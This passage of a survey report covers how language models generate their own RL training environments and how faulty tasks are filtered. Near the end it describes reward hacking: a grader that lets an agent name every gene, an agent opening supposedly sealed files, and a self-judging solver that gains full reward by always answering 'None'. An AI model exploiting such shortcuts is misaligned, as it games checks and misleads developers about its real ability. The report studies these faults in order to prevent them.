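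best(i, w) = max[best(i − 1, w), best(i − 1, w − weightᵢ) + valueᵢ],

where the second option applies only if item i fits. With 20 items and a limit of 100, the table has 2,000 entries. A program can fill it in with a few lines of code. A solver that works through the same table in words, and gets each entry right 99.9% of the time, would finish without an error only about 14% of the time.

In other cases, the program doesn't need to solve the problem. The subset-sum problem, for example, is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. Suppose the program picks 8 and 13, sets the target to their sum, 21, and then adds 3, 4 and 10 to the list as distractors. The solver has to search for a combination that works, while the scorer only has to add up the solver's numbers and check that they are in the list. The scorer would also accept 3, 8 and 10, even though the program built the problem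 from 8 and 13.

The published version of this environment uses 20 numbers at difficulty 3, which gives about a million subsets. The numbers are all between 1 and 50, so hundreds of subsets typically reach the same target, which makes the task easier. An environment can have the right structure and still be easy, so EvoEnv also measures how often the solver succeeds.

Zeng and colleagues built the 400 environments in RLVE by hand, using both forms of the asymmetry. They compare this kind of practice to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand when a calculator would be quicker. The answers have no value, but working them out may teach skills that help elsewhere. They also found that frontier models in 2025 often struggled to design tasks that are easier to check than to solve. EvoEnv gives its model examples to imitate, including subset-sum, and discards most of what it writes.

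### How an environment enters EvoEnv's pool

People supplied ten starting environments, four of them adapted from programming competitions. The tasks include packing, subset-sum, sorting, a number game and finding the links whose removal would split a network. The environments also give the model examples of several ways to score an answer, such as exact matching and partial credit.

At each training step, the model reads some examples and writes new environments. Each candidate then goes through five layers of automatic checks:

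1. The code is valid Python and contains the expected class and methods.
2. It runs on several random seeds and difficulty settings.
3. The same seed always gives the same problem and answer.
4. Different seeds and difficulties give different problems.
5. The scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered or badly formatted ones.

Code that passes all five can still compute something other than what the question asks for. The model therefore reviews each remaining environment three times, looking at the code, sample problems and reference answers. EvoEnv rejects the environment if any review finds a likely bug. The verdicts don't affect the proposer's reward, so training doesn't directly reward it for fooling the reviewer.

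To test the reviews, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 79 environments that had passed all five layers. It found bugs in 35 of them, so the automatic checks alone were unreliable. A single review by the 4-billion-parameter model caught only 34% of the faulty environments, while the three-review rule caught 88% and wrongly rejected about one in nine sound environments. The 88% is probably a lucky result, because three independent reviews that each catch 34% on average should together catch at most about 72%.

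Next comes the difficulty check, which requires the solver to get some of the environment's problems right and some wrong. The last check is a novelty filter. A separate small model turns the question template and the problem-generating code into numerical vectors, and the software compares them with those of earlier environments:

similarity = ½ × (closest match among questions) + ½ × (closest match among code).

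The environment enters the pool only if its similarity is below 0.8. Comparing the code helps catch an old task with a new story, and comparing the questions helps catch an old task with new code.

EvoEnv retires an environment from the pool after five passes of training and can then use it as an example in the proposer's prompt. This shifts training toward newer tasks, but EvoEnv keeps an original environment if retiring it would reduce the originals' share of the pool below 20%.

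### What EvoEnv achieved

Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps each. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in competition maths.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| DAPO on 17,000 fixed maths problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| RLVE's hand-made environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
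| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was already strong at reasoning, but EvoEnv raised its average score from 72.4 to 74.8, while the fixed problems and the hand-made environments both lowered it. The largest gains were 5.0 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 4.2 points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Both scores come from a single evaluation run.

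Shi and colleagues suggest that fixed tasks had become too easy or no longer suited the model. Easy tasks alone can't explain a fall of 7.6 points, though, because a model barely changes when it trains on problems it always solves. Training on a narrow set of problems may have weakened other abilities, or the training settings may have suited EvoEnv better than the alternatives.

The training records are consistent with the environments staying challenging as the solver improved. In the run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the environments became harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen RLVE environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. With a fixed set of training environments, that accuracy stayed near 72%.

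The proposer also improved, with the share of its candidates that ran successfully and passed basic checks rising from 53% to about 74%. By step 100, the pool had gained 840 new environments, or only about one in 15 candidates at the published setting of 128 per step. Number theory appeared in 68% of the accepted environments. Some later ones combined several familiar ingredients, such as one from step 69 that mixed subset selection, cycles, common divisors and prime numbers.

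The full reward raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score across seven benchmarks by 2.4 points. Without the part that rewards working code and suitable difficulty, the gain was 0.5 points, and without the novelty bonus it was 0.6. Both parts seem to matter. However, no experiment left the proposer untrained, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from learning to write better environments rather than from filtering many attempts.

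EvoEnv also covers only tasks with compact, automatic scoring and a single response. Shi and colleagues do not claim that it would work for open-ended judgement or for tasks that involve using tools over many steps.

### Environments with many turns

SPADE, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, extends the idea to tasks in which the solver acts repeatedly and sees the results. One model again fills both roles. In the main experiments, each cycle works as follows:

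1. The proposer reads a document from a collection of 15,000 maths and science texts. It also sees past environments that had a large hint gap, meaning that the solver did much better with a hint.
2. It writes a new environment in Python. The software starts the environment and tries a few actions, and the proposer gets up to five attempts to produce one that doesn't crash.
3. The model reads the code and writes a hint for the solver.
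4. The solver practises on each environment for four training steps. Some extra games with the hint measure the hint gap.
5. The rewards for both roles update the shared weights, and the model writes a new set of 24 environments.

The instructions require hidden information that the solver can discover only by acting, and partial credit along the way. One environment from step 384, a 376-line program, is based on a textbook problem about heating and expanding a gas. The solver works in a laboratory with a sealed chamber and isn't told the number of atoms or the starting volume and temperature. It can heat the gas, let it expand, cool it or measure its entropy, and each action changes what happens next.

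SPADE's game environments are far more complex than a list-sorting task, but they get less checking than EvoEnv's environments. The trial run can show that the program works, but not that its physics is right.

### How SPADE compares with hand-made environments

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 400 steps and compared SPADE with two alternatives. One was a pool of environments that the same untrained model had written in advance. The other was RLVE, in which the kinds of task are fixed but the difficulty rises as the solver improves. RLVE is a demanding baseline. Zeng and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 2 points higher when trained on RLVE than when trained on DeepMath-103K, a maths dataset that cost about $138,000 to build.

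| Average over eight benchmarks | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed pool written by the same model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| SPADE's gain over the untrained model | 5.2 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

SPADE led RLVE by 1.6, 1.7 and 5.3 points. Its lead over the fixed pool also grew, from 4.2 points at the smallest size to 6.9 at the largest. Liu and colleagues consider this second trend consistent with bigger models benefiting more from environments that adapt to them. But three model sizes are little evidence for a trend, and SPADE's lead over RLVE jumped partly because RLVE did unusually badly at the largest size. RLVE lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 61.5 to 56.9, although it raised the scores of both smaller models.

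Four of the eight benchmarks consist of automatically generated puzzles from a suite called Reasoning Gym. The 30-billion-parameter model gained an average of 13.2 points on these and 2.9 on the other four, which cover competition maths, science and coding. With the two smaller models, SPADE and RLVE scored almost the same on those four, and RLVE scored higher in competition maths. SPADE's advantage is therefore clearest on tasks that resemble its own training games.

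These results also complicate EvoEnv's comparison. RLVE improved the overall average of all three models here, including a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out long reasoning, so hand-made environments don't always harm models that already reason well. The outcome depends on the model, the benchmarks and probably the training settings.

### Simulated tools

In a second set of experiments, the proposer wrote environments with simulated tools, such as those of a bank or a support desk. A user gave three to five instructions one at a time, and code checked the result of each. The solver earned a reward only if it completed all the instructions. The documents here were programming code. The system also checked that the success tests ran without errors and that the tools could satisfy them.

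| Score before and after training | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 multi-turn | 22.0 → 32.3 | 35.4 → 41.8 | 49.0 → 54.7 |
| τ²-bench | 31.0 → 34.8 | 26.2 → 29.5 | 49.0 → 52.6 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 48.4 → 57.3 | 60.0 → 69.0 | 62.0 → 75.9 |

Every score improved, and at 30 billion parameters the gains were largest on the benchmark most like the generated environments. People had steered the proposer toward this format with instructions that described the same type of task as the benchmarks, although it didn't see any benchmark questions.

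The evidence is weaker for tool use than for games because Liu and colleagues trained no comparison models on fixed environments. They compared SPADE with published scores for other systems built to generate tool-use tasks. SPADE's largest model scored highest on BFCL and ACEBench-Agent, but its 52.6 on τ²-bench was below the best other system's 61.8. The systems also differed in their starting models, training data and test procedures.

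The extra checks missed some errors. In a banking environment, the user asks the solver to pay an invoice from the checking account, but the code tests only whether the solver paid the invoice. In a support-desk environment, the user asks for all new high-priority tickets. The code tests whether exactly two such tickets exist, not whether the solver looked for them.

### Which parts of SPADE mattered

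Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SPADE in the game experiments with the 30-billion-parameter model. The variety column shows the effective number of different environments divided by the number written, so 0.68 means that 100 environments are about as varied as 68 completely different ones.

| Version | Best average | Step of best result | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 | 303 | 0.68 |
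| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 | 399 | not reported |
| No documents | 53.5 | 111 | 0.04 |
| No memory of past environments | 53.2 | 111 | 0.69 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | 175 | 0.12 |
| No proposer training and no memory | 40.5 | 271 | 0.70 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 | – | – |

The documents supplied most of the variety. Without them, the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row between steps 290 and 312, changing little except the layout. During the same steps, the full system wrote environments about volcanoes, radar and quantum computing. The version without documents still beat the untrained model by 3.3 points, but its best result came at step 111, close to when its environments were most varied.

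Removing both proposer training and memory left the model 9.7 points worse than with no training at all. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing this version with full SPADE changes two things at once. The table also allows a cleaner comparison, between the version without memory and the version without memory or proposer training, which differ only in whether the proposer was learning. Their scores differ by 12.7 points, far more than the 1.4 points that proposer training added in Absolute Zero.

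The fixed pool that the same model wrote in advance raised its score by 1.2 points, so environments from an untrained proposer aren't necessarily harmful. The shared weights may explain the difference, because training the solver also changes the proposer, and without a reward for design, nothing prevents its environments from becoming less useful. The difference could also come from an unlucky run, since only one run of each version is reported.

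The GPT-5.5 pool produced only about 35% of SPADE's gain, even though GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model. Adapting to the solver may matter more than the writer's ability, but the comparison can't isolate either effect because it changes the writer, removes the memory and stops the environments from adapting all at once. The GPT-5.5 pool was also much less varied than SPADE's, despite using documents, which could explain some of the shortfall.

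Liu and colleagues took all of these scores from each version's best checkpoint, which they picked using the same eight benchmarks. This probably inflates every result a little. It also hides declines in the versions without documents or without memory, which could fall below the untrained model late in training, while full SPADE stayed strong.

People's choice of skills mattered too. The full system rotated through six skills, including logical deduction, spatial reasoning and causal inference. With only two, the gain over the untrained model fell from 8.1 to 3.5 points. This result, like the experiments with different numbers of RLVE environments, suggests that the range of tasks matters at least as much as their number.

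### How SPADE's environments changed

The proposer became better at matching difficulty to the solver's ability. The share of environments that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% early in training to 31% at the end, though more than two-thirds were still too hard or too easy.

The share of physics environments that stated the formula the solver needed also fell, from 25% early in training to 5% later. The instructions hadn't changed, so Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to training. The programs stayed at about 320 lines, with roughly the same number of hidden variables. The solver's overall win rate rose from 30% to 62%, so the environments didn't become harder as fast as the solver improved.

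Liu and colleagues list several limits. The proposer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express within its context, the amount of text it can handle at once. People designed the learning algorithm, and SPADE can't change it. Fixed benchmarks can't show whether reasoning keeps improving in an open-ended way.

### Rewriting existing tasks

A less ambitious approach is to have a model adjust tasks that already work. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer use, text-based games and coding. A separate language model writes a harder version of a task if the policy succeeds on it more than 80% of the time, and an easier version if the policy succeeds less than 20% of the time.

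The rewriting model also receives a summary of the policy's likely mistakes. This summary is based on criticism from a second model, which scores individual steps and trains alongside the policy. In computer-use tasks, a rewrite may add a hint about a button that the policy keeps missing, or remove a hint that the policy no longer needs.

The system accepts a new version of a task only after the policy has tried it. If the original pass rate was 90%, a harder version must have a pass rate between 20% and 90%, and if the original was 10%, an easier version must have one between 10% and 80%. These limits exclude impossible tasks, but a faulty test that rejects some correct answers could still make a task look suitably harder.

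The table shows success rates as the researchers made more of the system adaptable. The computer-use tasks come from two categories absent from training, and the household-game tasks take place in rooms the policy hadn't encountered in training.

| Test | Untrained | Policy trained | Step-scoring model also trained | Tasks also rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 16.1% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
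| Text-based household game | 44.9% | 59.3% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| LiveBench coding | 31.3% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

Rewriting tasks helped in all three settings, but training the policy on the original tasks produced most of the gain. The rewriting model had 4 billion parameters and received no training. In computer use, a task with a different goal also needs new checking code, so Wang and colleagues prepared alternative versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance. During training, the system could switch to one of these versions or change the hints, but it didn't have to write new checking code.

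## Environments produced in bulk by one model to train another

In SPADE and EvoEnv, the learner writes its own environments as it trains. A developer can instead have a capable model build thousands of environments in advance, then train smaller or later models on them. This leaves more time to check the environments, and one batch can serve many training runs. But the environments don't adapt as the learner improves. This may be one reason SPADE's model improved less with a fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 than with environments it wrote itself.

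### How Agent World Model builds an environment

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 build simulated apps in which smaller models could practise using tools. The pipeline follows the order of an ordinary software project, with the users' needs coming before the code:

1. Starting from 100 popular domain names, GPT-5 writes descriptions of apps. Filters keep those that involve creating, reading, changing and deleting records, and remove near-duplicates. This leaves 1,000 apps, in areas such as shopping, finance and travel.
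2. For each app, GPT-5 writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
3. It designs a database with the tables these tasks require and fills it with invented records.
4. It plans a set of tools and writes the Python code behind them. An agent can read or change the database only through these tools.
5. For each task, it writes a verifier that compares the database before and after an attempt.

Suppose the app is an online shop and one task is to cancel an order that hasn't shipped. Step 3 has to produce an orders table with at least one unshipped order. Step 4 has to provide tools for finding and cancelling orders, and the verifier from step 5 can check whether the order's status changed.

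The software runs each piece of code and sends any error message back to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries to fix it. Between 86% and 89% of the databases, sample records and tool programs ran successfully, after an average of about 1.1 tries. The finished environments are much larger than the games in the previous section, averaging 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

GPT-5 sets the reward based on the verifier code's findings and a record of the attempt, awarding 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. This helps when the environment malfunctions and the code gets the result wrong. An 8-billion-parameter learner scored 65.9 on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, when the reward used both sources, compared with 60.0 with code alone and 55.5 with a judge that saw only the attempt. The pipeline therefore depends on a strong model both to build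 the environments and to judge the attempts.

### What the learners gained

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments. The table shows the models' scores on three benchmarks that the pipeline didn't target, before and after training.

| Benchmark | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 (function calls) | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
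| MCP-Universe (real online tools) | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, but most of the gains came from easier tasks. On BFCL, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and 1.1 points on those that need many. Scores on real online tools remained low.

As with RLVE, the number of environments mattered. Training the smallest model on only ten environments made it much worse, while 100 gave large gains and 526 gave more. Results also depended on working code. When GPT-5 generated each tool's response instead of running a program, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 52.5 on BFCL, slightly worse than before training.

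A better builder also produces sounder environments. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the builder, 99% of the tool programs ran, compared with 77% for the open model Qwen3.5-122B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as reviewer, rated its own tasks as more feasible than Qwen's (3.84 against 3.15 out of 5). The comparison did not measure the gains from training on these environments.

### Testing a task by solving it

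Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of Agent World Model's tasks. Its failures on the rest don't show whether those tasks are difficult or impossible. Two models reviewed 100 of the environments. One judged that bugs blocked 14.0% of the tasks, and the other judged that they blocked 11.5%.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produces tasks for an agent that types commands into a terminal, such as analysing a log file or setting up a database. A model writes the instruction and a hidden description of the correct outcome, then builds a container (an isolated computer system) with the necessary files and writes tests for the finished task. These tests must fail before the agent starts, because otherwise it could pass by doing nothing. Finally, the pipeline removes impossible tasks by having OpenAI's o3 attempt each one 16 times and keeping only those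 it solves at least once.

This last check removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. Roughly half of these were easy enough for o3 to solve in all 16 attempts.

Training on these tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks from the same pipeline. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by people, its score rose only from 2.2% to 3.4%, or about one extra task. The best of the three trained models improved from 1.1% to 6.7% on that benchmark. Little of the improvement on the pipeline's own tasks carried over to this harder professional work.

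Requiring a trial solution also restricts the pipeline to tasks that some existing model can solve. This is not a problem when the learner is much weaker than o3, but a laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger model to test the tasks with. It could keep tasks that the model solves once in 16 attempts and train the model to solve them reliably. However, it would discard valid tasks that the model cannot solve along with the broken ones.

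### When the learner overtakes the builder

A learner can outperform the model that built its environments. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project by Renmin University of China and ByteDance, used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to build environments. The model searched the web for real data to put in the databases, wrote tools, and kept those that passed more than half of their tests. It then wrote tasks, which entered the training set only if an agent solved them in at least two of five attempts. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

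After training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3% on MCP-Mark, a test of working with real software services, while GPT-OSS-120B, which built the environments, scored 4.7%. The Qwen model also did better in all three areas of τ²-bench. Recursive self-improvement would need this kind of result. But before RL, the Qwen model had imitated 40,000 attempts by a version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, so the comparison doesn't show whether the environments alone would have taken it past their builder.

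Dong and colleagues also varied the number of environments. The average score on four selected tests rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all 1,978, though the gains shrank after the first 500.

*AutoForge* (2025) builds databases and tools from the documentation of existing tools. *SETA* (2026) converts varied sources into terminal tasks, then writes new versions of controlled difficulty. It produced more than 4,500 environments.

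### What an environment costs

Using GPT-5 to build the environments for Agent World Model cost $57.09 per 100 samples. If a sample means a complete environment, that is 57 cents per environment, or about 6 cents per task. Planning the tools was the largest expense. Using GPT-5 as a judge during training added up to $1.80 per step.

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost of $4.12 per environment for small game-like worlds written by Claude Sonnet 4. The team built these worlds to measure how agents learn, not to train models. Of 100 themes, 65 led to an environment that passed every check. If the average includes the failures, each accepted environment cost about $6.34.

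One of AutoEnv's checks compares an agent running on a weaker model with one running on a stronger model. If the weaker one consistently earns more reward, the environment probably rewards luck or contains a mistake, so the software discards it. Human review also helped. Environments passed all the checks for 80% of the themes that people had reviewed and edited, compared with 60% of those that a model wrote alone.

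These figures are far below Barber and Denain's $200 to $2,000 per task, but the products aren't equivalent. A human-made task at that price may involve expert knowledge, more complex software and repeated testing. A fairer comparison would count only generated tasks that meet a buyer's standards.

### Tasks based on the learner's failures

A model that builds environments offline can still respond to the learner by producing a new batch between training runs. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system, POET, that changed its environments alongside the agents in them and moved agents between environments.

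Dong and colleagues tried two such rounds. GPT-OSS-120B read the learner's failed attempts, listed the environments where it did worst and wrote guidelines for new tasks. On the database part of MCP-Mark, the 14-billion-parameter learner's score rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after the first round and to 38.1% after the second. Second-round gains were also smaller on the other two benchmarks. They didn't compare this with the same amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so it's unclear how much the diagnosis helped.

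*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) identifies abilities that an agent lacks by comparing its successful and failed attempts at tasks. It generates one environment for each missing ability and uses RL to train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, in each environment. A final model combines the adapters. This raised scores by 15.3 points on τ²-bench and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the gain was 8.4 points larger than that of SWE-RL, an alternative training method. Scaling Intelligence Lab's post on *TRACE* reports that performance on τ²-bench keeps improving as the number of targeted abilities rises to four. TRACE adapts an agent to one kind of work at a time, so these results show less about general ability.

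*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, measures difficulty with two solvers. Kimi K2.6, an open model, reads a computer science paper and writes a question with a scoring rubric. A weak solver with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion then answer it. The question passes only if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak one averages below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise Kimi K2.6 reads the results and tries again.

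Without this loop, the weak solver averaged 67.7% and the strong one 69.6%, so the questions hardly distinguished between them. With it, the averages were 45.8% and 77.2%. Each accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds produced questions that were too easy. More than 10,000 papers yielded about 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check left 1,300.

In law, by contrast, Kimi K2.6's first questions were too hard, and the weak solver averaged 15.9%, with many zeros. A judge without fixed thresholds therefore asked for questions on which the weak solver's results varied more, and the solver's average rose to 28.3%. The table shows the results of then training the weak solver on each kind of question.

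| Training of the 4B model | Computer science, first-draft questions | Computer science, revised questions | PRBench-Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| First-draft questions | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| Questions revised by the loop | 0.774 | 0.632 | 0.441 |

Kimi K2.6 both supplied the training reward and graded the computer science answers, so some of those gains may reflect its grading preferences. The legal result is stronger evidence, because PRBench-Legal is an existing benchmark and GPT-5 did the grading. There, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 397-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.404. In scientific reasoning, however, the revised questions raised the score on an outside benchmark by only 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 for ordinary generated questions.

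Kulikov and colleagues then used Kimi K2.6 to improve its own instructions for writing questions. It analysed failures, edited the instructions, and kept an edit only if the new version did better on papers set aside for testing. After more than 100 accepted edits, the share of questions that separated the two solvers had risen from 62.1% to 79.6%. One new rule required questions that a solver couldn't answer without reading the paper. Another stopped the rubric from deducting points for errors, because these deductions had often penalised the strong solver by mistake.

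Here a model became a better task designer without any change to its weights, a small example of AI improving the process that produces training data. But the measure was the share of acceptable questions. A higher share mainly saves computing time and doesn't show that a learner gains more from each question.

### Does a better solver design better environments?

Recursive self-improvement would be more plausible if training a model to solve tasks also made it better at designing them. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using Qwen3-4B and a grid puzzle. The model must plan a route for each of several agents so that they reach their goals without colliding or stepping into holes.

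The researchers' program generates the puzzles. For each of eight grid sizes, from 3×3 to 10×10, the designer sets three numbers: the share of training puzzles, the share of cells with holes, and the share of puzzles in which an agent has to wait for another to pass. The model trains on 4,000 two-agent puzzles, takes a fixed test, reads a breakdown of its failures, and chooses the 24 numbers for the next round. After three rounds, the researchers test it on puzzles with three, four and five agents.

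The table gives the percentage of valid solutions. In the third row, the original model chooses the settings while the learner continues to improve. In the last two rows, the learner's latest version chooses them.

| Who chose the settings | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| One random choice, never changed | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Original model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
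| Latest version | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| Latest version, given full details of the RL method | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

The latest version was the better designer at every number of agents, by 6.5, 5.5 and 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues think learning to solve the puzzles made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses.

Judging by the settings, at least part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. In its first redesign, the original model put every training puzzle on the four smallest grids, although the test also covered larger ones. The latest version kept all eight sizes and put only 5% of the puzzles on the largest, where it was learning little. A fixed rule to include every size would have prevented the original model's worst mistake.

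The last row also shows that the result depends on the prompt. Adding details of the RL algorithm and its settings lowered the latest version's result on three-agent puzzles by 12.8 points, about twice its gain over the original model. With that prompt, it designed worse training than a random choice. The researchers chose the better prompt after comparing several on the same kinds of test puzzles, with the latest version as designer, so the choice may have favoured that version.

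The test world is also very narrow. The designer can't change the rules, the reward or the type of task, and only adjusts settings for the puzzles it has just practised. The experiment compares only two designers, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear only as solvers, so it doesn't show whether the small model designs better training than a stronger one would. A recursive process would need each new version to design better than the last, preferably on tasks it hasn't trained on. The result is still encouraging for that idea, because the experiment isolates the link between solving tasks and designing them, which most experiments don't test.

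### Who builds environments in the industry

Companies use both people and models to build environments. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek built a pipeline to create thousands of executable environments for DeepSeek-V3.2. Alibaba's Tongyi team has described a similar pipeline, but used it to produce examples for a model to imitate instead of tasks for RL. Neither company released its pipeline or its environments. Other large developers, including ByteDance and Meta, are also studying the method, but their research doesn't show how much of a flagship model's training uses generated tasks.

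*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which people remain central. A data team agrees on acceptance criteria, runs the model to find its weaknesses, and writes new tasks with help from a coding agent. The customer accepts or rejects each task before any training begins. Experts either write the tasks or maintain the pipeline that generates them, and in both cases they have to define what counts as a correct result. The prices that Barber and Denain heard are consistent with skilled labour still being a large expense in this market.

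Luo and colleagues tested whether an agent could replace the team. They gave it an existing task and records of six attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked for one new task that would test the same weaknesses. To be usable, the new task had to avoid eight serious defects, such as a verifier that never checks the answer or a problem that only changes the names in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had to solve it in one to four of six attempts. The score also depended on how many of the original weaknesses the new task brought out, with a maximum of 1.

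| Agent writing the tasks | Usable tasks | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 19% | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21% | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 15% | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19% | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10% | 0.097 | $4.81 |
| Kimi K3 with 180 minutes instead of 45 | 60% | 0.541 | $12.62 |

The agents' main problem was getting the difficulty right. With 45 minutes per task, at least 75% of each agent's tasks were too easy or too hard, although those of suitable difficulty usually tested most of the weaknesses they were meant to target. An agent can find out how hard a draft is only by running the learner on it, and both that and revising the draft take time. When Kimi K3 had four times as long, it produced roughly three times as many usable tasks, at almost the same cost per usable task.

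DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only agent that wrote tasks for itself. It got the difficulty right more often than any other agent, in 25% of cases, but seven of its 12 tasks of suitable difficulty had a disqualifying defect. Staying close to the original problem is an easy way to match its difficulty, but the check for copied problems penalises this. Any help it got from knowing its own abilities didn't make it a better designer overall.

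Even the most expensive usable task cost much less than a typical human-made one, but the figures exclude the cost of running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the judge. The job was also deliberately simple, since people had already chosen the subject, defined the format and supplied a good example. Luo and colleagues evaluated the tasks without training a model on them, so a task that met every criterion might still teach a model little.

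## Faulty generated tasks and the checks that keep them out

A generated task of the right difficulty can still be faulty. Such faults are easy to miss, because a broken task can produce the same mix of passes and failures as a good one. A task can be wrong in at least four ways:

- **An ambiguous answer.** A puzzle asks what a Python program prints, and the program prints a set of words. Python may list them in a different order each time the program runs, but the verifier accepts only the order it has stored.
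- **A verifier that tests something other than the instructions.** *Veritas* (2026), which introduces a system for generating verifiers and also audits existing ones, describes a task about finding genes whose activity differs between samples. The grader's measure of precision ignores wrongly named genes, so an agent loses nothing on it by naming every gene.
- **A leaked solution.** The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes generated tasks built around "black-box" programs. The agent was supposed to treat them as sealed, but it could open the files and take them apart.
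- **An impossible goal.** The instructions ask for a refund in a simulated shop that has no tool for refunds.

An impossible goal mostly wastes computing time, while a lenient verifier or a leaked solution can teach the policy a shortcut.

### Training with and without a gate

The usual defence is an admission gate, the set of checks a generated task must pass before a model trains on it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues compared the importance of the gate with that of the reward. One small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acted as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver predicted the output. The researchers varied three things:

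- **The gate.** When on, it admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When off, it admits anything the software can parse.
- **The solver's reward.** A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the true output. A self-judging solver makes 16 attempts, and each earns the share of the 16 that give the same answer.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's pass rate. For a grounded proposer, a pass means matching the true output. For a self-judging one, it means matching the output that the proposer itself predicted.

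They ran seven of the eight combinations, first in Python and then in a small artificial language. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-judging | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-judging | Self-judging | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
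| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Self-judging | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-judging | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Self-judging | Self-judging | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it, whatever the reward. The result was the same for two other skills, writing code and finding an input that produces a given output.

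### Why bad tasks earn high rewards

A self-judging solver, which is rewarded when its attempts agree, can earn more from a bad task than from a sound one. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts at a sound program agree. Each of those earns 10/16, or about 0.63. A program that crashes has no true output, but if the solver learns to answer "None" every time, all 16 attempts agree and each earns 1. GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts, and here there are none, so nothing corrects the habit. In the two Python runs with a self-judging solver and no gate, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0 within about 200 steps.

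Grounded solvers failed for another reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on the order of a set, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Pu and colleagues argue that this made even the true outputs useless as a reward. The proposer's own reward may have added to the problem. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a task that the solver never gets right, but the formula in *Survive or Collapse* has no such exception, so an unpredictable program can receive the maximum reward. The finding that no reward works without a gate therefore covers only a few rewards, none of which are based on regret.

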